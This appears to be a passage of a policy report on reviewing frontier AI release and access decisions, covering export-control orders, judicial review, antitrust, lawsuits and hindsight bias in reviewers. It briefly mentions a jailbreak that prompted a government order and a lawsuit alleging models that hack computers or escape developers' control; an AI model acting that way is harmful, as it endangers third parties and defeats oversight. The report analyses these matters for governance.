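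The claim is largely right about published weights, because nobody can recall the copies. If outside checks are scarce, regulators should use them on these releases first. The FRONTIER Act partly reflects this difference. It treats publishing the weights of an existing model as a substantial modification, which requires a new report, but the developer could still publish the report and the weights together.

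A developer can also reduce the problem by offering a model as a hosted service for some months before publishing the weights. A reviewer who found a serious fault during that period could still prevent publication, which is irreversible.

Wrongly refusing access can also cause permanent losses. If a company refuses a hospital access to a model in April and intruders exploit an unrepaired flaw in June, granting access in July can't undo the break-in. Compensation might cover part of the damage if the hospital could prove that the model would have found the flaw in time. Late access could still help the hospital fix other flaws before anyone exploited them.

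Setting a date to reconsider a refusal may be the most useful remedy if the refusal was a mistake. If the company must decide again after 60 days, the hospital may lose two months. With no date, the mistake could last until a competitor releases something similar. Sexton accepts the same principle for vetting, and wants any decision to block or release a model to be time-limited and as reversible as possible.

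### Who reviews the vetter

A vetting body sees only models that somebody wants to release, so it would never have received Anthropic's internal Model 2. Neither Hassabis's essay nor Sexton's memo contains a procedure for an applicant a company has turned away. Sexton would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure first access to new models, but someone would still have to decide who counts as trusted.

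The executive order tells the Department of Homeland Security to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". A hospital could cite that passage in a letter to the department but could not sue on it, because the order expressly creates no rights enforceable against the government.

People who vet models before release can also wrongly block or approve one, and the secrecy of the federal framework would make either mistake hard to detect. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing frontier models before release is reasonable in principle, but she finds no published account of what brings a model under review, when the 30 days begin or what happens when they run out. When she wrote in August, about 100 organisations had early access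 to models, and officials had published no criteria for choosing those organisations.

Critics with different politics share her concern. The libertarian think tank Cato (2026) objects that the framework is hidden and does not identify the trusted partners. The progressive Center for American Progress warns in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a president could secretly give one party's national committee early access before an election and deny it to the other's. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller developers have also complained, because officials may be deciding who gets a head start.

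The public may also see less of the government's test results. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the order took effect.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them, and an attacker could learn which methods worry the government. De Mooy replies that export controls have handled this problem for decades. The government published the encryption key lengths that made a product subject to them, but kept its assessment methods classified. It could likewise publish the abilities that trigger a review of a model without publishing the tests.

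She would also give a developer a written explanation of any restriction, a stated way to get it lifted, and the right to appeal to another government authority. If the review period ended without a decision, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it. That would prevent officials from blocking a model by doing nothing. But an understaffed office could miss the deadline on a dangerous model, and if the developer then published the weights, the release could not be undone. Allowing only a hosted release when the deadline passes would be safer.

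The Center for American Progress goes further and wants courts, and possibly Congress, to be able to overturn any government restriction on a model. Hassabis describes no appeal for a developer whose model fails, though FINRA has an appeals process for the firms it disciplines. Critics who propose an appeal mostly have developers in mind. A hospital left off the list of trusted partners would need its own standing, and a rule requiring officials or the company to explain why it was excluded.

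## The case for leaving disputes to courts and legislatures

Courts already hear challenges to official decisions, so an appeal does not require a new institution. Congress can also decide how much power officials have over a release. On this view, Congress should write narrow rules for restricting a model, judges should enforce them, and companies should otherwise stay free to decide what they sell and to whom.

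Several critics of the June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 hold parts of this view. They write mainly about government power over releases, and none of them considers a body that would hear complaints about refusals. The conclusion that nobody needs such a body is therefore this report's inference from their arguments.

### Limits on the government

The Cato Institute calls the present arrangement "a licensing system in disguise". Testing is officially voluntary, but a company that declines may face retaliation and has no formal way to dispute it. Cato dislikes the idea of approving AI systems the way drugs are approved, but argues that even such a system would have powers defined by Congress, published reasons for decisions and a way to appeal them. It wants Congress to create a regime limited to significant risks, with checks on the regulators.

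Another essay from the Cato Institute criticizes the June order on rule-of-law grounds. People should know the rules that bind them, but the public learned of this order from Anthropic. They should be able to adjust before a rule applies, but hardly anyone in the industry expected export controls. Similar cases should be treated alike, so if the danger was hacking skill, officials should have been preparing letters to other companies with comparable models.

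The Atlantic Council has the most specific plan. The Commerce Department would publish its criteria for restricting a model, and Congress would then put them into law. Commerce's export-control bureau could act only on a written finding from CAISI, the department's testing office. Before suspending a widely used model, officials would have to find broad, ongoing harm and send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence, and the company could appeal.

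The June order lasted 18 days, so the expiry date would not have shortened it. The written finding would have made more difference, because Anthropic could have answered it.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who was about to join OpenAI, agrees that the government had created a licensing system whose requirements nobody knew. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, he argues that developers recover much of a model's cost in its first few months on sale, so every week of delay is expensive. He proposes private auditors, possibly licensed by the government, to check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, rather than leaving everything to courts and legislatures. He discloses an affiliation with Fathom, which promotes this idea.

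### The legal basis of the June order

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of sensitive goods, software and technology. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security usually does this by putting items on a public control list, which exporters check. Model weights were not on the list in June 2026. A Biden-era rule would have added them, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025.

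The bureau instead used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that the bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that officials had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

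The letter cited two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* One is a regulation about military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Yet the order covered every foreign national, including Canadians. The letter did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models enabled.

The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The official text at govinfo requires the Commerce Secretary to consider likely end uses and end users when choosing the level of control. The same part of the Act has several departments identify these technologies together, so a challenger could ask whether they had ever identified models like Fable 5.

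Even if Commerce could control the models, it had to show that using one over the internet counts as exporting it. The regulations treat the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Giving a foreign engineer at Anthropic the weights of Mythos 5 probably qualifies. But a customer of the hosted service sends a prompt and gets an answer without ever seeing the weights or the code.

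The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to describe that exchange as a release. In 2016 the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to foreign remote access, apparently because members thought existing law did not cover it. The bill is some evidence of a gap in the law but not proof, since legislators also pass bills to remove doubt.

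Commerce's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay counters that the regulations exclude object code, the version of software that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. This comparison to ordinary software helps foreign users inside the United States more than users abroad, because the deemed-export rule only concerns people in the country.

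Rozenshtein raises another possibility, that a model's answer might itself be an export if it helped someone build a cyberweapon, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. But the letter named the models and did not mention particular answers. This theory would also support blocking dangerous answers more readily than blocking all use. To justify a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Fable 5's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers, a claim Anthropic disputed.

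It is not clear that sanctions law would have worked better. The Treasury has used it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, but Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The government therefore seems to have fairly strong authority over weights but weak authority over hosted access, though no court has ruled on either.

### What a judge could have reviewed

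People harmed by a federal agency's decision can usually sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. A judge can examine the evidence the agency relied on and set the decision aside if it is unlawful or arbitrary. The Export Control Reform Act removes most of this protection. Justia's *50 U.S.C. § 4821* (2024) exempts export-control functions from the procedure act's rules on rulemaking and hearings, and from its whole chapter on judicial review. The two exceptions concern procedures for penalties. The National Academies describe a similar exemption in the export law of 1979.

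A challenger can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or that officials plainly exceeded the powers Congress gave them. The second argument, called an *ultra vires* claim, rarely succeeds. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court likened it to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company brought such a claim after Commerce put it on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour. A federal appeals court in Washington refused an injunction because the company had not shown a clear enough breach of the statute.

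Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued in June, had to take this route. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5 and reports its argument that the order exceeded the export-control statute. A judge would have considered whether Commerce could regulate hosted access at all, but probably not whether the Amazon jailbreak was serious enough to justify a shutdown. Legion needed to show that the order plainly exceeded the government's power, so the Harvard Law Review essay's conclusion that the legal basis was "novel and uncertain" might not have been enough.

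Congress learned little about the evidence when it questioned Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler at the July hearing. S&P Global reports that he declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said assessment was CAISI's job. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications but need not approve an "is informed" letter. Commerce can therefore act alone when it uses this power, its fastest, and a court can review very little of what it does.

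Kessler expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases, but said more regulation did not necessarily mean more national security. New criteria alone would not give a company much protection. The Atlantic Council wants courts to enforce the criteria, which would also require Congress to restore ordinary judicial review of these orders.

### When officials do nothing

Under section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can also compel agency action "unlawfully withheld" or unreasonably delayed. A hospital might hope to use this power if officials left it off a list of approved users.

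*Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) makes it difficult to challenge an agency's inaction in court. Environmental groups argued that the Bureau of Land Management had failed to protect possible wilderness areas in Utah from off-road vehicles. The law required the bureau to preserve the land's suitability as wilderness, but did not specify how. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that a court can act only when an agency has failed to take "a discrete agency action that it is required to take".

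The June executive order's instruction to help hospitals get security tools "where appropriate" is much too vague to meet that test, and would be even if the order did not disclaim enforceable rights. Congress could create a specific duty by requiring Commerce to decide each hospital's application within 30 days. Under *Norton*, a judge could then order Commerce to decide, but not to approve the application. If Congress put the scheme under the export-control statute without changing the exemption, a judge could not even order a decision.

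None of this applies when Anthropic or OpenAI refuses someone access on its own initiative, because a private company is not a government agency.

### When a company must supply

American law generally lets a business choose its customers, within limits set by contracts, discrimination law and special rules for industries such as railways. Antitrust law can also require a monopolist to deal with its rivals, but only in narrow circumstances. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a law firm that used AT&T's phone service sued Verizon for giving rival companies poor access to its local network. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, reasoning that forcing a company to share what it has built may discourage investment, and that courts are badly placed to set the price and terms.

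The court left room for cases like *Aspen Skiing* (1985), which it placed "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. The owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains had ended a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell lift tickets to that rival even at full retail price. Ending a profitable arrangement suggested that the company would accept a loss to damage a competitor. Verizon, by contrast, had never sold the disputed services voluntarily, and they were not otherwise on the market.

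That difference would probably defeat a claim over a model such as Anthropic's Model 2, which the company never offered. A claim over restricted access might be slightly stronger. Suppose Anthropic sold Mythos 5 to a security firm for a year, then launched a competing service and cut the firm off while still selling to others. If Anthropic had monopoly power and lost money by refusing, the firm would have an argument under *Aspen Skiing*. A hospital refused access would not have this argument, because it does not compete with Anthropic and refusing it does not help Anthropic keep a monopoly.

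European law goes further. The *Android Auto* judgment of February 2025 concerned Google's refusal to let an Italian app for finding and booking charging points work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Under older case law, a dominant company usually had to share its infrastructure only if a competitor could not do without it. The EU's Court of Justice held that this condition does not apply when the company built a platform for other businesses to use as well. Refusal can then be an abuse if access would make the app more attractive to consumers, even if the app can survive without it.

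A model that a company built and uses only for itself would still fall under the stricter test. A model that the company already offers to outside software firms looks more like Android Auto, but the applicant would first have to prove that the company was dominant, which is hard while several developers sell similar models, and then that the refusal harmed competition. The court accepted that a company may refuse access that would compromise the platform's security, and developers would surely rely on that. The company would at least have to prove the danger to a regulator or a judge, which no American company has to do when it rejects an applicant.

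Companies have less freedom when they hold back together. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) describes a proposed class action by paying subscribers, who say the companies unlawfully agreed to slow AI development. The subscribers do not object to one company slowing down on its own for safety. In late October, the two sides were still arguing over whether SpaceXAI could leave the case and go to arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). If the subscribers win, companies that want to withhold dangerous models together will need legal permission, but a customer refused by one company will be no better off.

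### Suits over releases

The courts offer more to people hurt by a released model. They can claim damages if they can prove that the developer's negligence or a defect in the product caused their injury. States can also sue under consumer-protection laws. Florida did so in June, accusing OpenAI of misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. The state Attorney General's complaint asks for money and court orders.

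Some of these cases seek to control future models as well as address past harm. In September, Florida asked a judge to let OpenAI build new models only under outside supervision, and the judge had not ruled by mid-November. Eight other states sued in October. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that the states want financial penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. A judge who granted either request would create a form of supervision through a lawsuit.

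On 12 November, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports for the Associated Press that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models.

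The groups rely on California's unfair competition law, which lets private plaintiffs seek an injunction, but not damages, over unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), a blog post based on the complaint, lists the practices they challenge. These include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, and the deployment of systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. The groups also call this conduct a public nuisance.

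To sue under this law, a plaintiff must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim is plausible. The nonprofits will find a complete freeze harder to justify, because past intrusions are evidence against particular systems and safeguards, and the executives' warnings quoted in the complaint concern AI in general. A judge might be more willing to order specific safeguards.

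A day after the suit was filed, no court had ruled on it. The requested order would treat every new model alike, including any that a hospital could safely use to repair its software. Hospitals are not parties to the case, but Congress could weigh their interests as well. Swenson notes that Democrats, who won control of Congress in the November midterms, have stressed the need to regulate AI.

### Delay, secrecy and expertise

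Lawsuits are slow compared with releases. Legion told the court that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained after the fact" (quoted in The Next Web). The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and the company had dropped its claims by 7 July (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). Courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has already ended if it is likely to recur and would always end too soon to litigate, but Legion did not ask for that. The Android Auto judgment came more than six years after the app's owner first asked Google for access.

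Defenders of the courts can point to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Judge Rita Lin in California issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March. That was quick for a court, but it came 23 days after the formal decision, longer than the June order on Fable 5 lasted. A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, though the challenger has to persuade the judge with very little evidence.

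The case also shows that a court can examine records that officials keep secret. In her final judgment in August, Lin relied on an internal Pentagon memorandum that gave Anthropic's dealings with the press as a reason for raising the company's risk level. MyJoyOnline's *Trump administration illegally retaliated against Anthropic, judge rules* quotes her writing that national security "is not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". Judges can also read classified evidence in private, but then the other side cannot answer it.

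Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no notice or chance to respond. Anthropic could have made a similar constitutional claim against the June order, because the export-control exemption does not bar such claims. It negotiated instead, and told The Next Web that it was grateful for the administration's "ongoing partnership". A company that needs officials' goodwill for its next release may not want to sue them, so the courts may never hear from the party with the most evidence.

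Judges are not AI experts, but the parties can explain the technology to them, and a federal judge can appoint a neutral expert. In one case, the judge understood the AI system better than the Pentagon did. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports Judge Lin's finding that the Pentagon's assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding" of how Anthropic's technology works, which Anthropic could easily have corrected.

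But technical understanding does not settle what the law allows. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a parallel case under a different procurement statute. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the statute in Lin's case required sabotage or subversion by an adversary, while the one in the Washington case also covered any person who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions.

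The appeals court let the Pentagon stop using Claude and forbid its contractors to use Claude in their work for the department. It did not order Anthropic to supply Claude for those uses, so the company remained free to refuse but lost business for doing so. The court did not decide whether the refusal was right, because the statute did not require it to.

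## Whether reviewers can judge a past decision fairly

A review panel or a court usually examines a release because something went wrong. Its members therefore know the outcome, which the company could not have known when it decided. Hindsight bias may then make the harm look more predictable than it was. Because of outcome bias, people also tend to think worse of a decision that ended badly, even when they know exactly how likely the bad result was. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, a law article, argues that these biases make people judge past conduct more harshly than they would if they had not heard about the accident. If reviewers of AI decisions do the same, they will punish companies for bad luck, and companies will learn to withhold systems.

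### What knowing the outcome does to judgement

Fischhoff (1975, reprinted 2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave more than 350 students in Israel short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814. The students estimated the probability of each of four possible endings. Some read only the account, while others also read a final sentence that stated one of the endings as fact. For most of them that sentence was false. Students who had read an ending rated it, on average, 10.8 percentage points more likely than those who had not, and the increase appeared in all 24 comparisons. In one group, the estimate for a British victory rose from 33.8 to 57.2 per cent.

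Fischhoff then asked 80 other students to answer as they would have without knowing the ending. The probabilities they gave the reported endings were still 9.2 points higher than those given by people who had not been told. Another 94 students had to guess the answers of people who did not know the ending, which is very close to a reviewer's job. Their guesses were 8.7 points too high on average.

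Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed that the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution from early defeats. Similarly, a reviewer who reads a company's files after a break-in may focus on the one memo that predicted it and overlook a dozen equally worried memos about things that never happened.

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a successful attempt from 2021, with 890 people and an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The failures are a good reason not to rely on the exact size of the effect, but a weaker reason to doubt that it exists, because other researchers have found it among surgeons, physicians, nurses and voters, as *Ex Post ≠ Ex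 Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) recounts.

The evidence for outcome bias is more consistent. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 American students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but had an 8 per cent risk of killing him. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although they knew the risk both times. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether the outcome should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

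Twenty students is a small sample, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people and found a larger effect, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. Each participant saw only one ending, as a real reviewer would. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count showed an effect of 0.64 standard deviations. So a panel whose members sincerely agree to ignore the outcome may still be influenced by it.

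The same bias can affect how reviewers judge refusals. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 40 students rated people's choices between gambles and learned what the rejected option would have paid. They rated a man who took a guaranteed $200 lower if he would have won $300 by gambling than if he would have won nothing. This effect was about half as large as that of money actually won or lost. So a panel that knows intruders later broke into a hospital may be too hard on the company that denied the hospital a model. But people rarely find out what a rejected applicant would have done with a model, so in practice this bias will mostly affect judgments of releases.

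### From mock juries to an expert panel

Kamin and Rachlinski tested hindsight in a setting closer to a legal case. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a drawbridge in Duluth. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the river in winter and raise the bridge if ice threatened to block it. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth paying only if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10 per cent a year.

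Some students heard the evidence as a planning hearing before any flood, and 6 of 25 (24 per cent) would have hired the operator. Others heard nearly the same evidence as a trial after a flood, and 15 of 26 (57.7 per cent) held the city liable for not hiring one. A third group heard the trial with a judge's warning about hindsight and a request to think of other ways events could have gone. Of these, 14 of 25 (56 per cent) held the city liable, so the warning made almost no difference.

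The experiment does not show which group was right about the river. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened, in which case the participants in the planning hearing were too relaxed. But the city had to decide beforehand, and most of the mock jurors condemned a choice that three quarters of the people in its position would have made.

Judges have more practice than students at setting information aside, and some research finds them less prone to hindsight bias than juries. But in an experiment with 167 federal magistrate judges, published in 2001, hindsight had a significant effect on their decisions. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, found that judges struggled to disregard information they were legally required to ignore. One explanation for hindsight bias, reported in Palo Alto University's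 *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, is that people who want to know why something happened look for facts that point towards it and give little weight to facts that pointed the other way.

Mock cases are good at isolating a cause. Researchers decide at random who hears about the flood, so a large difference between the groups probably comes from knowing about it. These cases are much weaker evidence of how big the effect would be in a standing body of experts. Kamin and Rachlinski's students worked alone, had ten minutes to fill in a form, and heard no instructions on the burden of proof. An AI review panel would have weeks, would hear both sides, and would argue among themselves before publishing reasons. Members who had examined many uneventful releases would also know how often a frightening memo is not followed by any harm.

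Expertise could make things worse if it made panel members more confident that they would have seen the harm coming. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reviews experiments in which factors outside the law affected judges, as well as field studies that found such effects in real courts. No known experiment has tested a panel of AI specialists. One could be run cheaply by giving half of them the full file on an old release and the other half the same file with the outcome removed.

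### When the outcome is fair evidence

A reviewer who ignored every outcome would also make mistakes. Baron and Hershey told their students everything the physician knew, so the patient's death gave them no further information about the quality of the decision. A real company knows things that the reviewer does not, and it may want to hide them. Baron and Hershey accept that the outcome is then a reasonable clue to what the decision-maker knew. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts have never systematically considered when outcomes should count as evidence.

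Suppose a company reported a 2 per cent chance that a release would lead to a serious attack. Before anything happens, a reviewer thinks it 80 per cent likely that this figure was right and 20 per cent likely that the true chance was 20 per cent. If an attack then occurs, the two possibilities have weights of 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 and 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.040, so the reviewer should now think it about 71 per cent likely that the company's figure was too low.

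That is ordinary reasoning from evidence, not bias. It would justify a closer look at how the company arrived at 2 per cent, but it would not show that the company was careless, since an honest team with good tests can also get a number wrong.

### How blame makes refusal the safe choice

To illustrate the incentives, suppose a release has an expected benefit of $30 million, of which the company earns $8 million as profit and its customers and the public get the rest. The release also has a 2 per cent chance of causing $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $20 million, so the expected net value is $10 million and the release is worth making.

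If a reviewer fines the company 1,000 whenever a release does harm, and never looks at refusals, the company expects to pay 20 to earn 8. It will therefore refuse, and the world will lose an expected 10. A reviewer who judged the decision perfectly would impose no fine, because the release was sensible. Real reviewers would probably fall between the two. If they wrongly condemned the release in 60 per cent of the cases where it did harm, the expected fine would be 0.02 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 12, which is still more than 8, so the company would still refuse.

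Suppose the reviewer also examines refusals and charges the company 10 for a wrongful one. Refusing would then cost the company 10 and releasing an expected 4, so it releases. But the reviewer can charge for a refusal only if it can show that the benefit of release would have been greater than the expected harm of 20. If it can show this for one wrongful refusal in five, the expected charge for refusing falls to 2, and the company refuses again.

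| What the reviewer does | Company's expected result if it releases | If it refuses | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +8 | 0 | Release |
| Fines only unreasonable releases, without error | +8 | 0 | Release |
| Fines every harmful release | −12 | 0 | Refuse |
| Wrongly fines 60 per cent of harmful releases | −4 | 0 | Refuse |
| The same, and charges 10 for every wrongful refusal | −4 | −10 | Release |
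| The same, but can prove only one wrongful refusal in five | −4 | −2 | Refuse |

Without a reviewer, the company makes the right choice here only by luck. It would also release a model with a 10 per cent chance of the same harm, because it would still earn 8.

The value of reviewing refusals therefore depends on how well anyone can estimate the lost benefits. If honest estimates of the benefit range from 15 to 50, a reviewer cannot tell whether the refusal was wrong. Better evidence is sometimes available. If a company had 200 qualified applicants for 50 partner places, it could choose among them by lottery, and a reviewer could later compare how many flaws the accepted and refused applicants had repaired. A competitor's release of a similar model would also give some idea of what the refused applicants had missed. A reviewer may have no comparison for a model that stays inside the company,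 such as Anthropic's Model 2.

Reducing the reviewers' bias would help even if nobody could measure lost benefits. In this example, the company breaks even when reviewers wrongly condemn 40 per cent of harmful releases. If that rate fell to 30 per cent, the expected fine would be 6 and the company would release.

Defensive refusals can even make a decision-maker look better. Suppose the surgeon in Rosenbacke and colleagues' example has 90 patients with a 1 per cent risk of dying in surgery and ten with a 20 per cent risk. If he operates on all of them, he can expect 2.9 deaths, a rate of 2.9 per cent. If he turns the ten away, his expected rate falls to 1 per cent. If half of those ten then die without an operation, five of them will have died instead of the expected two, but a league table of surgeons' death rates will show an improvement.

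An AI company that reviewers rank by security incidents could improve its ranking by accepting large banks as customers and rejecting small hospitals with weak security, even though those hospitals may need help most. Reviewers could discourage this by comparing incidents only among customers of similar risk, and by reporting how many applicants in each risk group the company rejected. They would need to set the risk groups themselves, because the company would benefit from classing its customers as riskier than they were.

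### Ways to reduce the bias

The obvious remedy is to tell reviewers to judge the decision process and the information available at the time. The law already requires this of judges. Rachlinski, Guthrie and Wistrich (2011), in *Probable Cause, Probability, and Hindsight*, point out that the standard for probable cause is the same whether a judge rules before a search or after learning what the police found. A review panel needs a similar rule, because without one its members would not even be trying to answer the right question.

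The rule is unlikely to be enough on its own, though. Kamin and Rachlinski's own warning failed, and they list earlier studies in which urging people to try harder or rewarding unbiased answers also failed. Some studies reduced the bias by making people write down reasons events might have turned out differently. A panel could require each member to do this before voting, which would take perhaps an hour per case.

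If reviewers rely on interviews, the people they interview may also misremember what they predicted. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When asked up to six months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually gave to events they believed had happened. Employees who say after an attack that they always thought it likely may be sincere but mistaken. A record written before the decision, as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, avoids this problem, especially if it includes numbers such as the 2 per cent above.

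A company that expects a review may write its record with the reviewer in mind, so the panel should be able to compare that record with the test results and staff messages of the time. The panel should also ask for warnings about earlier models that did no harm. If staff had written similar memos before each of the last six releases, a memo before the seventh was weaker evidence of danger than it now seems.

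Hiding the outcome from reviewers should work better than asking them to ignore it, if they are like the judges whom Wistrich and colleagues tested. Kamin and Rachlinski discuss a proposal to split trials so that jurors decide whether the defendant was negligent without knowing the outcome. They think this may be the only way to remove the bias completely, but doubt that jurors could be kept from guessing that an accident had happened. The same problem would arise with famous AI incidents. For example, anyone qualified to judge OpenAI's testing in the summer of 2026 would have heard about the break-in at Hugging Face.

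Refused applications are much less well known, so in most of those cases it would be practical to shield the panel's members from the outcome. The panel's staff could prepare a file that ends on the day of the decision, and the members would rule on that file. They would then learn what happened afterwards and consider only whether it suggested that the company's evidence was false or incomplete. This would let them use the outcome as a clue to what the company knew, and they would have to explain any change to their first ruling.

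Random selection deals with a different distortion, which comes from how cases reach the panel. Among 100 releases that each carry a 2 per cent risk of harm, about 98 will cause none. A panel that hears only about the other two may conclude that the company is reckless. Drawing some cases at random would also show it ordinary decisions, including refusals that nobody complained about.

Reviewing a random sample of decisions can also expose bad ones that would otherwise stay hidden. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), a study carried out with the help of judges and police in Utah, analysed a random subsample of warrants and found cases in which the judges' review had clearly failed. For AI, sampling suits applications for access, which may number in the hundreds, but a company releases so few frontier models that a panel could examine them all.

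### How far to defer to the company

A reviewer can also allow for its own bias by deferring to the original decision. An American judge, for example, may uphold a search warrant that she would have refused, if there was a substantial basis for issuing it.

In the numerical example, the verdict could depend on how far an AI panel defers. With a benefit of 30 and a possible harm of 1,000, the release is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below 3 per cent. In Fischhoff's first experiment, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If the same happened to panel members who would otherwise have agreed with the company's estimate of 2 per cent, they would put the chance at almost 4 per cent and the expected harm at nearly 40. They would then condemn a sound release if they decided the question afresh.

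A deferential panel would ask instead whether 2 per cent was a reasonable estimate. If competent specialists at the time would have given estimates anywhere from 1 to 5 per cent, the panel would uphold the release. The doubling is only a rough guide here, because Fischhoff's students gave even the least likely ending about a 6 per cent chance. But he found that the effect was stronger for unlikely endings, and catastrophic harm from a release is presumably unlikely.

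Deference is risky because the company profits from the release and may choose an estimate that justifies it. Deference could also make review nearly useless to rejected applicants, because a company can almost always point to some way a model might be misused. A panel could defer on technical estimates but decide for itself whether the company followed its own published criteria and considered safer forms of access. Hindsight has little effect on those questions, and the company has no special expertise in answering them.

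The right standard also depends on the remedy. A fine or a public finding of fault should rest on what the company could have known when it decided. A panel deciding whether to suspend a hosted model, or to have a hospital's application reconsidered, should use everything known today, including any harm that has occurred. Deferring to an original estimate now known to be wrong could leave a dangerous model running or keep the hospital waiting.

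## How review bodies at international institutions have worked

Reviewers can judge a past decision fairly and still achieve nothing, because they depend on others to act on their findings. International institutions have had this problem for decades. Treaties and national laws shield them from most lawsuits, so courts can seldom order them to pay compensation or change a decision. The World Bank hears complaints from people harmed by projects it funded, and the UN Security Council hears complaints from people whose assets it has frozen. Neither has a reviewer for cases where it wrongly refused to fund a project or wrongly left assets unfrozen. The UN's reviewer has had much more power over the outcome than the World Bank's.

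### The Inspection Panel

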